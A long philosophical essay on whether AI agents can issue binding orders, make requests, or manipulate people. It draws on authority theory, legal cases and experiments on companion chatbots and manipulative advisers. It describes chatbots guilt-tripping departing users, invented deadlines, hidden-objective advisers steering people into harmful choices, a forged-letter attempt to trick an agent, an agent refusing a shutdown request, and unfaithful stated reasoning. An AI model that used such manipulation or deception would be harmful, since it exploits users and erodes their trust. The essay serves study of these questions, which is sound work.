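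Raz does have a further requirement that seems to involve a mind. In *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985), he held that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how they ought to behave. The random keystrokes fail this test, even if nine is the best time to open. The fixed roster program passes if its message presents the shop's view of when its staff should come. The agent's message has the form of a view about what the worker should do, and the agent can defend it by citing the roster. But it is *someone's* view only if the agent is someone or the owner has adopted it. The words "at least presented as" make the requirement easier to meet, seemingly to allow for insincere officials who present a directive as their view without believing it. They could also cover a firm that presents its agent's decisions as its own.

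An old objection to Raz, which Himma uses as a title, is that being smarter than someone doesn't give you a right to tell them what to do. Suppose the worker's sister is so good at planning that the worker would manage her week much better by doing whatever her sister says. If she ignores her sister's plan, she may be foolish, but she hasn't disobeyed anyone, and her sister has no right to reprimand her for skipping a shift. The same is true of a language model. Its good judgement gives the worker a reason to rely on it, as she might rely on a good map, but she isn't accountable to it.

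The philosopher Stephen Darwall develops this thought into a different theory of authority in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). He discusses someone who is standing on another person's foot. A bystander can point out that it hurts, which is a reason for anyone to want the foot moved. The person in pain can also demand that the other get off, which presupposes the standing to make that demand and to hold the other to account. Darwall thinks that orders and requests give reasons that depend on this kind of standing, and that they presuppose that both parties can recognise such claims and hold themselves to them.

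Darwall offered a counterexample to Raz's theory, and Raz replied. According to McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, the reply seems to depend on two principles about knowledge or justified belief. The worker needs some way of telling that the agent plans well, such as a long record of sensible rosters. But she could also know that her sister plans well, so it is hard to see how knowledge alone would make her accountable to either of them.

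On Darwall's view, a model can do what the bystander does and tell the worker that her colleague has worked six days in a row. To make a demand of its own, it would have to be able to hold her accountable and be accountable in return, which is doubtful if nothing can be good or bad for it. Himma's 2024 book reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that authority is a relation between personal beings, which are aware of themselves and of each other and can communicate. Himma counts a dog as personal in this sense, but an agent that is aware of nothing would not be, even if it were intelligent enough to plan a month's shifts perfectly.

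### Authority on loan from the firm

The worker may have a duty to open at nine even if the agent has no authority of its own. The agent Luna hired the two full-time workers at Andon Market, but Andon Labs employs them. Lichtenberg quotes the company's statement that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone."

Employees agree, within limits, to work when their employer tells them to, whether through a manager, a notice board or a language model. When the model posts a nine o'clock start, it triggers a duty to the firm that the worker took on when she accepted the job. She can't ignore that duty just because she thinks ten would be a better time. A duty can therefore be peremptory in Hart's sense even if the thing that triggered it intended nothing.

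Human managers mostly have authority of this kind too. A manager whom the firm dismissed yesterday can't order anyone to open today, even though his mind works as it did before. This makes the agent's position less strange than it first appears. The threat behind its warnings also comes from the organization it works for. Himma argues that instructions have authority only if a threat of some sanction backs them, and at Andon Market people at the lab carried out the dismissal that Luna recommended.

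The worker's duty to obey the agent covers only what the firm is entitled to require and has let the agent decide. If the agent tells her to lend her car for a delivery, she has no duty to do so, because the firm has no right to her car. A human manager who asks for the car also exceeds his authority, but he may still be asking her for a favour, which may give her some reason to agree. When the agent exceeds its authority, there may be nobody asking her for a favour.

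Borrowed authority also requires that someone actually granted it. Lichtenberg describes a test in which journalists at Fortune tried to trick Vendo, another of the lab's agents, which was buying supplies for a conference. One editor had a language model write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo refused. It would have complied if it had believed the letter, but the letter still would not have authorised the request. Similarly, a text from someone posing as the shop's agent has no authority over a worker, even if the worker believes it.

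The employment contract and Raz's theory can give different results about whether staff have a reason to follow an agent's orders. An agent that draws up clumsy rosters fails Raz's test because it doesn't help the staff act on their reasons, but they may still owe it to the firm to turn up, at least until they persuade the firm to replace the agent. An excellent agent from a rival shop might pass the test, but the staff owe nothing to the firm that runs it.

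### Official decisions that no official made

Governments also use computers to generate official communications, and courts have had to decide whether these count as exercises of authority. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned an Australian who owed a large amount of tax and interest. A tax officer entered information into a template, and the computer system produced a letter. According to the letter, the tax office would accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, including the interest. Pintarich paid it. The office later told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed interest.

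Two of the three judges in the Full Court of the Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter appeared to express a decision to waive the rest of the interest, but no official had reached that conclusion, so there was no decision. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, because machines now produce many decisions with little or no human thought.

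The majority's test resembles the intention theory of speech acts, since it requires a state of mind behind the words. Such a test can harm the person who gets the message. Pintarich could see only the letter, and it looked exactly like a real decision. The Canadian tribunal took the opposite approach when it held Air Canada to its chatbot's words, though that case concerned a company's misleading information rather than an official's power.

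German law does not always require the mental process that the Australian majority found missing. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority can issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means. Administrative acts include binding orders to individuals, so a citizen can come under a legal duty even if no official has thought about her case. But another legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have no discretion or room for judgement. If the citizen reports relevant facts that the automatic process would miss, the authority must take them into account.

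The two legal systems conflict less than they seem to. In Australia, too, some statutes provide that a computer's decision counts as an official's, which would be unnecessary if the computer's output counted by itself. In both countries, legislators can pass a rule that gives a machine's output the force of an order. The German limits also suit the fixed roster program much better than the agent. The program looks up a table, which leaves no room for judgement, while people use agents for tasks that require it, such as deciding which of two tired workers should come in.

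Even a valid automated order determines only what the law requires. Enoch notes that the rules of chess give people chess reasons and codes of macho honour give them honour reasons, such as a reason to challenge someone to a duel. A man can admit that he has an honour reason to fight and still ask whether he has any real reason to. Enoch thinks "legal" in "legal reason" works like "imaginary" in "imaginary friend", so having a legal reason doesn't guarantee having a real one. If a tax demand is lawful and the tax is fair, the citizen presumably has a real reason to pay, but the machine that produced the demand didn't make the tax fair.

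### Pleas when nobody suffers

A firm can authorise a model to assign shifts, but it can't give the model the needs of someone who is lonely or has a sick child. Enoch suspects that many requests give reasons in several ways at once. They draw attention to what the asker needs, hint that the asker will return the favour, and give a reason robustly. Even if nobody wants or suffers anything, a request can still give reasons in some of these ways.

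Suppose the agent writes, "Please come in. Nobody else is free, and the owner's son is ill." If both statements are true, the agent has pointed out two good reasons, and the worker can act on them out of sympathy for the owner. The message can also trigger a reason of self-interest, because the agent may assign her better shifts later if she helps now. If the agent writes that its own son is ill, that claim gives her no reason to come in, because the agent has no son.

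*How Requests Create Reasons* helps to explain the difference. According to the paper, requests create reasons by making an existing duty more specific. We all ought to help others sometimes, for example, but we can largely choose whom to help and when. A neighbour who asks for help moving her sofa this afternoon turns this general duty into a reason to help her then. If the duty is to help beings that can benefit, the owner's need can make it specific in the same way, whoever reports it. A companion chatbot that writes "Please don't go, I'll be so lonely without you" reports only a need of its own, and if nothing in the chatbot is lonely, the user helps nobody by staying.

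The user may have other reasons to stay, since she may enjoy the conversation or expect to feel guilty if she leaves. The guilt resembles the dictator's anger because the plea has changed her circumstances so that leaving now has a drawback. That doesn't give the chatbot a claim on her, and she could relieve the guilt as well by reminding herself that nobody is lonely as by staying.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that models have no claim even to ordinary conversational courtesy. If you ask a stranger whether he needs help and then walk off as he starts to answer, you treat him badly. People in a cooperative conversation owe each other what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to take the other's conversational goal properly into account and act accordingly. Someone who benefits from this respect without returning it is free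 riding. But a user who closes the tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it no apology. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no such respect for the user, because if it did, she would have to return it.

Some people say they feel pressure to be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who dislike hurting a dog in a video game. The players know the dog isn't real, but their feelings about the pretence affect the rest of their lives. This could also explain why some people hesitated to switch off the pleading robot at Duisburg-Essen.

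The argument relies on the judgement that closing the tab wrongs nobody, which someone who thinks models might have interests could question. A lack of discursive respect also wouldn't show that we owe models nothing. Almotahari accepts that toddlers and dogs can't return this kind of respect either, and says that we act more like caretakers when we talk to them. We still owe them a good deal, because things can go well or badly for them.

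Almotahari gives a similar explanation of why present models aren't owed respect. Being treated with contempt can make a person feel small, and if the feeling is intense or lasts long enough, it can amount to harm. Almotahari thinks present models can't suffer this harm. If developers made a model that could, the same reasoning would be a reason to think it was a cooperative speaker, and people would owe it respect in return.

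A model with interests could give people reasons to act even without the complex intentions that Enoch requires. A hungry baby's crying gives its parents a reason to feed it because the baby needs food, whether or not the crying counts as a request. Similarly, if being shut down or left alone were bad for a chatbot, the user would have some reason not to do it, and the chatbot could tell the user about that reason by pleading, even if the plea were not a full appeal.

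A plea is much better evidence of a need in a baby than in a language model. Babies cry more when they are hungry, and they didn't learn to cry from written examples. A model has learned from many human pleas, and its developers may have rewarded it for keeping people in the conversation, so it could write "I'll be so lonely" whether or not it had any feelings. Refusing to be shut down isn't much better evidence. When a journalist in the Fortune test asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, it refused. But it had also refused to buy firearms and edible insects, so it may have refused only because the request didn't fit its task.

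If researchers found evidence that such a plea tracked something bad for the model, the user would have to weigh it against her own needs. Unlike an order, a plea isn't supposed to exclude competing reasons. She might stay for ten minutes and then go to bed, as she might with a lonely friend.

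## What separates manipulation from open advice?

A chatbot can give advice without having authority over the user or needs of its own, because it can point out reasons the user already has. But it can also get someone to act by inventing reasons or playing on their feelings. Suppose a woman's subscription to an online language course runs out on Friday, and the course's chatbot sends her one of two messages.

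The plain message reads: "Your subscription ends on Friday. You practised on 22 days last month, as your account page shows. Another year costs $60, and the company earns money if you renew. If you only want the vocabulary lists, they are free."

The tearful message reads, "Only three hours left to save your progress! After all the work I've put into teaching you, it would break my heart to see you give up now." In fact, the company keeps everyone's progress for a year, and the chatbot won't be sad if she leaves.

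Both messages have the form of advice in Searle's sense, since they present renewing as good for her, and both may work. The plain one is open because she can check the reasons and knows who profits. Most people would call the tearful one manipulative, but it is hard to say why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement. It is not obvious what these tactics have in common, or whether they all require a manipulator with intentions.

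### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They call an influence hidden if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so. Elsewhere they add that the influence is intentional.

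The invented deadline fits this account as long as the user can't easily find out that it is false. The guilt doesn't fit, because she may see that the chatbot's line about its broken heart is meant to make her feel bad and still feel bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection with guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to miss. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of websites that make cancelling a subscription so tiring that customers give up, even though they know exactly what the site is doing to them.

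Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. But they also describe coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option. A customer who abandons the cancellation form after twenty minutes didn't assent to the obstacle, but she had another acceptable option, which was to spend ten more minutes on the form. So an influence that someone notices can be neither persuasion nor coercion, and it may still be manipulation.

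A defender of the account also has to specify what must be hidden. Klenk asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence came about. If hiding how the influence came about were enough, the plain message would be manipulative whenever it wasn't labelled as written by an AI, however accurate it was. Klenk also has the moral worry that, if exposing an influence stops it from being manipulation, victims can seem responsible for getting better at spotting it.

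### Trickery and pressure

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* treats it as the most influential one. Noggle holds that there are norms for beliefs, desires and emotions. For example, people should believe what is true and feel guilty only when they have done something wrong. On his account, to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these norms. This explains what is wrong with both the invented deadline and the guilt.

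Whether someone is manipulating another person depends on the influencer's own ideals for what that person should believe and feel. A salesman who passes on a false deadline that he believes is real is therefore not manipulating anyone. Someone who makes a friend feel guilty about planning to cheat an elderly relative may just be trying to make her feel what she ought to feel.

On Noggle's account, a manipulator must intend to make the other person go wrong by the manipulator's own standards. Klenk offers a counterexample in which Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat his food "or I will hurt myself." If he means it, her belief that he will hurt himself is true and her alarm is appropriate, yet he still seems to be manipulating her.

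Some philosophers respond by treating pressure as a second kind of manipulation. Someone applies pressure by making refusal unpleasant, for instance by nagging, sulking or threatening to end a friendship. Pressure falls short of coercion if the other person still has an acceptable alternative. A chatbot that messaged a user every hour until she renewed her subscription would be pressuring her even if all its messages were accurate. People who apply pressure usually intend to, but the account need not require intent, since a cancellation form can wear customers down even if its designer didn't mean it to.

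But costs are often legitimate. If the price of the course really goes up on Saturday, waiting will cost the user money, and an honest adviser should tell her so. The account therefore needs a way to tell fair costs from unfair ones. It also leaves out manipulation that involves no pressure, such as a false compliment on the user's accent that might get her to renew.

One could combine the accounts and say that manipulation works by trickery, pressure or getting round someone's reasoning. The AI researcher Zachary Kenton and colleagues have proposed a definition of this kind. Klenk objects that a combined definition inherits the mistakes of each account. Such a definition would also group together problems that need different remedies, since a disclaimer can expose hidden influence but won't stop a chatbot from nagging.

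### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, manipulators don't care whether they show people reasons. An influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. Mark says whatever will get Carola to eat. He manipulates her if he is indifferent to whether she has good reason to do what he wants, even if he doesn't want her to make a mistake.

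On this account, wording alone doesn't determine whether a message is manipulative. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, applies the same idea to a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she has worked out that they will win her the election. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating the voters.

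If so, the plain message would also be manipulative when sent only because it sold more subscriptions than the tearful one. This is hard to accept, because the user has the relevant facts, can check them, and knows that the company profits. The company's motive does give her a reason to distrust its next message, since the company would switch to the tearful one if that sold more. But the motive doesn't show that this message has manipulated her.

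People who dress up for a job interview raise a similar problem. Klenk mentions them as an example of influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, yet doesn't look like manipulation. But many of them choose the suit because it makes a good impression, and would wear something else if that worked better. One could defend them on the grounds that the suit shows the employer they take the job seriously, but the politician's arguments also show the voters something, so it is difficult to excuse the applicants and still condemn her.

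The table shows how the accounts classify three ways of getting the user to renew.

| Account | Requires an intention? | Invented deadline | Obvious guilt trip | Plain message, sent only because it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, on the original definition | Manipulative, unless she could easily find out | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Trickery | Yes, to make her fall short of an ideal | Manipulative | Manipulative if the sender thinks that guilt is uncalled for | Not manipulative |
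| Pressure | Not necessarily | Manipulative to the extent that it rushes her | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Indifference | No, a function is enough | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |

### Can something without intentions manipulate anyone?

The accounts that require an intention suggest an argument like the one about requests:

1. Manipulating someone requires an intention to influence her.
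2. Language models have no intentions.
3. Therefore, language models manipulate nobody.

The first premise requires less of a speaker than the matching premise about requests, because a manipulator needn't intend the victim to recognise what the manipulator wants. A chatbot with aims but no communicative intentions could therefore manipulate people even though it couldn't ask them for anything. This makes the second premise harder to defend, because it has to rule out every kind of intention.

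A defender of the argument can say that people who call a chatbot manipulative really mean the people behind it. That is plausible if a marketing manager told the chatbot to make customers feel guilty, but not in an imaginary case from Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), in which the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors summarize their own work. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that users will find interesting, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views far-right videos calling for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching, and some may buy guns. The horrified viewers, at least, seem to have been manipulated, although the engineer had no idea that this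 would happen.

Pepp and colleagues therefore try to define manipulation without intentions, as influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making. By itself, this definition covers too much. They imagine Daniel, who has been sober for three months since leaving a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he feels an intense desire to get drunk. The stranger's face has influenced him without engaging his reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. To exclude such cases, Pepp and colleagues add that the tendency to influence people in this way must be part of why the behaviour occurs. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching for longer than they would rationally choose to. The effect of the stranger's face on people like Daniel doesn't explain why the face looks as it does.

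This condition works much like the function theory of directives, and imitation is a problem for both. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating the novels and websites in their training text. If the course's chatbot writes about its broken heart only because thousands of marketing emails contain similar lines, it is unclear whether the condition applies. The condition clearly applies if developers then reward the chatbot for renewals and the habit survives because of that reward.

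Klenk similarly replaces the manipulator's aims with functions. For example, a company can use software that shows visitors different versions of a subscription renewal page and keeps the one that gets the most renewals. If that version works by making people feel guilty, nobody at the company may have chosen guilt or even read the page. The page still has the function of getting people to renew, and the software kept it regardless of whether it gave them reasons to.

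Klenk admits that generative AI might be manipulative by nature on this account, which would make the label useless for telling good uses from bad. The risk seems smaller for a model trained only to predict text. It is indifferent to reasons, but it doesn't have the function of influencing anyone, which the account also requires. It is harder to argue that fine-tuned models aren't manipulative. People rating a model's answers may prefer one because it gives good reasons or because it sounds confident, and training rewards the model equally in both cases.

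Klenk suggests detecting indifference in practice by comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons. The tearful message would fail this test badly, but the plain one would pass even if the company sent it only for the money. For judging the text itself, this test gives a more plausible result than the definition does.

### Thinner intentions, and victims without a manipulator

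One can also keep the manipulator's mental states but require less of them. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, does this for deception. Berger uses "g-beliefs" and "g-desires" for any states that guide behaviour in the way that beliefs and desires do, so that a system acts to promote what it g-desires in the situation it g-believes it is in. As on Dennett's theory, even a thermostat has some, though with extremely limited content. The chatbot strategically deceives the user about the deadline if

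- its message causes her to believe in the deadline,
- it g-believes that there is no deadline, and
- the message results from its g-desire that she believe in the deadline and its g-belief that the message will make her do so.

A chatbot that had confused this offer with another one would give her false information without deceiving her in this sense. The difference matters to developers because giving the chatbot the right terms can fix confusion but not deception, since a chatbot that deceives already has them. But Berger's definition applies only to false beliefs, so it doesn't cover a guilt trip that the user sees through.

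*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) starts from the victim instead. In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Klenk argues that whatever was wrong with how Othello came to his belief would still be wrong if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, it would be tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. Klenk concludes that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice, such as a violation of their right to the truth, explains it in the right way.

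So someone could accept that chatbots manipulate nobody and still hold that the user who renewed because of the false deadline is a victim of manipulation. The company might have committed the injustice by putting a chatbot in charge of its customers without checking what the chatbot wrote to them. It is hard to say what people are entitled to, though. Customers surely have a right not to be given false deadlines, but it is less clear that they have a right not to be made to feel guilty.

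### Four dimensions instead of a definition

Carroll and colleagues describe four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation can differ and discuss how researchers might measure each one, but they don't settle on one definition.

| Dimension | Applied to the course's chatbot | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing users would increase the reward it gets in training | A system may not act on an incentive, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance |
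| Intent | One can understand it as planning how its message will serve an objective | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this, but leaving it out would count accidents as manipulation |
| Covertness | The user is unaware of how it is trying to change what she does | Users are ignorant of many things about a system, and it is unclear which of them matter |
| Harm | She is worse off overall than if it had not sent the message | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

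One sign of "intent" would be a chatbot changing its behaviour to keep its influence, for instance by switching from guilt to flattery when a user writes that guilt doesn't work on her. "Intent" here doesn't imply that the system has a mind.

Influence can have some of these dimensions without the others. Making people register as organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, partly because people tend to stick with the default, but many consider this beneficial. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't change them. Carroll and colleagues therefore resist treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Separating the dimensions also lets developers work on one without resolving the others. For example, the company could stop rewarding its chatbot for renewals without first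 deciding whether the chatbot intended anything.

### What the user would choose with more time and information

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation without reference to the speaker's mind. Tarsney argues that a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous regardless of what happens inside it. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the hearer further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has been shown all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think about it. She need not reason especially well. She would be endorsing a choice for herself as she actually is, much as a well-informed friend might advise her.

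To avoid paternalism, Tarsney uses the hearer's own informed judgement as the standard, rather than what is good for her. Otherwise, a chatbot could exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to someone who, fully informed, would still prefer to stay on the sofa, and its makers could deny that it was manipulating her. Tarsney also wants AI to meet stricter standards than people do. We tolerate some exaggeration from advertisers because we have learned to allow for it and because they are not much cleverer than we are. Both reasons may fail for AI systems that can write a different message for each of millions of people.

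The definition gives an odd result for the two messages. Suppose the user would endorse renewing after reading everything relevant and thinking it over for a weekend. The tearful message then moves her towards that choice, so it isn't manipulative with respect to it. Tarsney's parallel definition for beliefs does count the message as deceptive about the deadline. But if the chatbot dropped the deadline and kept the guilt, there might be nothing left to object to. Klenk's discussion of Othello suggests that the definition leaves out how a person is influenced. Even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how Iago got him to believe it. Likewise, the user could be glad that she renewed and still resent how the chatbot got her to do it.

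Tarsney might accept this, since the standard is meant to limit harmful effects, not to analyze the everyday concept. Another advantage of the standard is that researchers could measure it by comparing what people choose without the message, what they choose after reading it, and what they endorse after long, informed reflection. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for even a single model, and so proposes training other AI systems to flag misleading statements and add the missing context.

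Tarsney also rejects the requirement that manipulation must be covert, because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who recognize them as advertisements and political messages. Carroll and colleagues could answer that these people still don't understand *how* the message works on them. But the user may understand well how guilt works and renew anyway.

### Bad weather and sad films

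Accounts of manipulation that don't require an intention may seem to imply that almost everything is manipulative. A grey sky can put someone off a walk she would have enjoyed, and a sad film can leave her too gloomy for a party, but neither appears to manipulate her.

The weather is fairly easy to exclude. Rain keeps people indoors, but that isn't why it rains, so rain fails the condition that Pepp and colleagues add. An estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing to make a house smell homely may well be manipulating buyers. The same smell drifting in from a neighbour's kitchen may have the same effect on them, but it isn't there because of that effect. Tarsney's definition applies only to language, so it excludes both smells and avoids the objection, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

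Films are a harder case, since a sad scene is often there because it makes people cry. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their combined definition might wrongly include a story that plays on the emotions. For Pepp and colleagues, it matters whether the film bypasses anyone's decision-making. Most films don't push the audience towards any particular decision, and people usually choose to see a sad film knowing it will be sad.

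A film that ends by asking for donations is more like the tearful message. But sadness can help people appreciate a reason. Pictures of a real famine may show viewers better than a table of figures why they should give money. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking give most smokers no new information, but they don't clearly seem manipulative. The tearful message is different because it makes the user feel guilty about a heartbreak that doesn't exist.

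Accounts of manipulation that don't require intentions can exclude the weather and most films, but only by adding a further standard, such as whether the influence bypasses reason or leads people away from what they would endorse. Accounts that require intentions need a further standard too. A passenger who yells to warn a driver about an accident intends to influence him but isn't manipulating him, so an intention to influence someone can't be what separates manipulation from advice.

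### Advice from something that can't be persuaded

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, objects to the influence of chatbots even when nothing about it is hidden or false. Monti draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which someone picks effective means to an end. In communicative action, speakers claim that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere, and each can challenge the other's claims.

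Monti argues that a chatbot can't take part in a conversation as an equal, because it has no experience of a world it shares with the user and can't revise its developers' guidelines. It may convince the user of something, but she can't convince it of anything, even if it writes that she has. Monti thinks explanations would help, such as showing which sources in the chatbot's training most affected an answer. This would treat the user as someone who is owed an explanation, but it wouldn't make the conversation reciprocal.

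By this standard, even the plain message is one-sided. Suppose the user replies that she is about to spend a year on a ship without internet access. A good chatbot would then advise her not to renew. Monti allows that models adapt to what users write, and for practical purposes this may be all the responsiveness the user needs. But if the company had told the chatbot never to recommend cancelling, and it obeyed, no reason she gave could change its advice. A human salesperson under the same rule could complain to his boss or quietly tell her to cancel. Monti's claim that chatbots can't contest such rules is probably too strong for current agents, since Vendo refused some of what people told it to do. Monti could reply that those refusals also came from its developers.

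Advice can be one-sided without being manipulative. Readers can't change what a clinic's leaflet says, but accurate information about doses doesn't manipulate them. A chatbot, unlike a leaflet, seems to listen, so a user who thinks it has weighed her objections may trust its recommendation more than the same words in print. A company that wanted its chatbot's advice to be open would therefore have to tell her if some of her objections couldn't change its recommendation.

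### Advisers that can't report their motives

Suppose the user asks the chatbot why it recommended renewing, and it answers, "Because you practise so often." That may be a good reason to renew, but it may not be why the chatbot recommended it. Training may have made it recommend renewing to everyone, and it could still give each person a plausible explanation, since models can write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. If advice is open only when the adviser can report its motives accurately, a chatbot's advice may never be open.

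That would be too strict, because people often don't know their own motives either. A doctor may sincerely believe she prescribes a drug because it works best, when dinners paid for by its manufacturer have influenced her. A public record of the dinners protects her patient better than her honest account of her reasons. Similarly, the company can tell the user that it earns money from renewals, even if the chatbot can't tell whether this affects its advice.

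Tarsney proposes going further by attaching the exact model version, the prompt, and the full unedited output to whatever an AI system writes. A user would probably learn more about the advice from a prompt like "Get as many people as possible to renew" than from the chatbot's own explanation. But a prompt doesn't reveal how training has changed a model, and the company may not know either. The engineer in the Instagram example could have disclosed everything he intended without warning anyone about the videos.

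How much this matters depends on how far the user has to trust the chatbot. She can look up how often she practised and what the course costs, so she can judge the plain message without knowing why the chatbot sent it, but she can't easily check whether it left out a better and cheaper course. Somebody else could test the chatbot by changing who profits. If it recommends this course only when the company earns money from it, and recommends a rival's course to the same users when the rival pays, its advice depends on the payment, whatever reasons it gives.

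## What experiments and law say about manipulation by chatbots

A tester can change who profits from a chatbot's advice and see whether the advice changes, without deciding whether the chatbot intends anything. In most experiments on manipulation, researchers likewise replace intention with something they can control or observe, such as the chatbot's instructions, its reward in training, the wording of its messages or their effect on people. The European Union's ban on some manipulative AI systems also applies whether or not anybody meant them to manipulate.

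### Chatbots that plead when people say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion chatbots write when users try to leave. Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. Farewells appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and were more common in longer ones.

The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They classified 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps as manipulative, with shares ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.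 Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, or described it holding the user back by force. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

The researchers identified manipulation by wording instead of intention, which makes mild cases hard to judge, since a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. Wording also doesn't reveal where a tactic came from. Most of the apps earn more when people stay longer, so a company may have instructed or trained its chatbot to keep them talking. But users create the characters on Character.AI, and a user may have made a clingy one. A model may also have learned such lines from fiction. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave without these tactics, but one exception is not enough to show that the profit motive explains the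 difference.

To measure the effect of these tactics, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six prepared lines, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Average time until leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
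| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A promise to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative lines kept people longer than the friendly goodbye, but the plea, which comes closest to an appeal to sympathy, had the smallest effect. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt or enjoyment made people stay. Curiosity helped explain why the promise of "one more thing" worked, and anger helped explain why people wrote more messages after all five lines. The researchers had doubted that a single short chat would produce much guilt, and someone who has talked to a companion chatbot for months might react differently.

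They also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of the participants answered politely. One reassured the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough." Almotahari thinks nobody owes a machine this kind of courtesy.

The most effective line also looks the most like a trick. The researchers took it from replies they had collected from the apps, and Jessie sent it regardless of what the conversation had been about, so the "one more thing" it mentioned probably didn't exist until someone asked about it.

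### Advisers with hidden instructions

An instruction is perhaps the most natural substitute for an intention, because the researchers know exactly what they told the chatbot to achieve. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three AI advisers. The participants faced imaginary decisions about purchases or about emotional problems such as conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself. The first adviser tried to benefit the participant. The second had a hidden objective of steering the participant towards a harmful option. The third had the same hidden objective and a set of psychological tactics for achieving it.

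In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative adviser, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative adviser. The paper gives both 28% and 36% for the neutral adviser in these scenarios, but the gap is large with either figure.

The extra tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched, but they may have made the manipulation easier to spot. In the financial scenarios, 29% of people whose adviser had the extra tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only the hidden objective. Most people in both groups still found their adviser helpful.

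The experiment shows that an adviser working against people can lead them to worse choices. It does not show how much the secrecy mattered, because the manipulative advisers both had different aims from the neutral one and hid them. A fourth adviser that openly told people it earned a commission on the harmful option would have helped separate the effect of the aims from the effect of hiding them. If people had followed that adviser as often as the manipulative ones, a disclosure rule would protect them less than one might hope.

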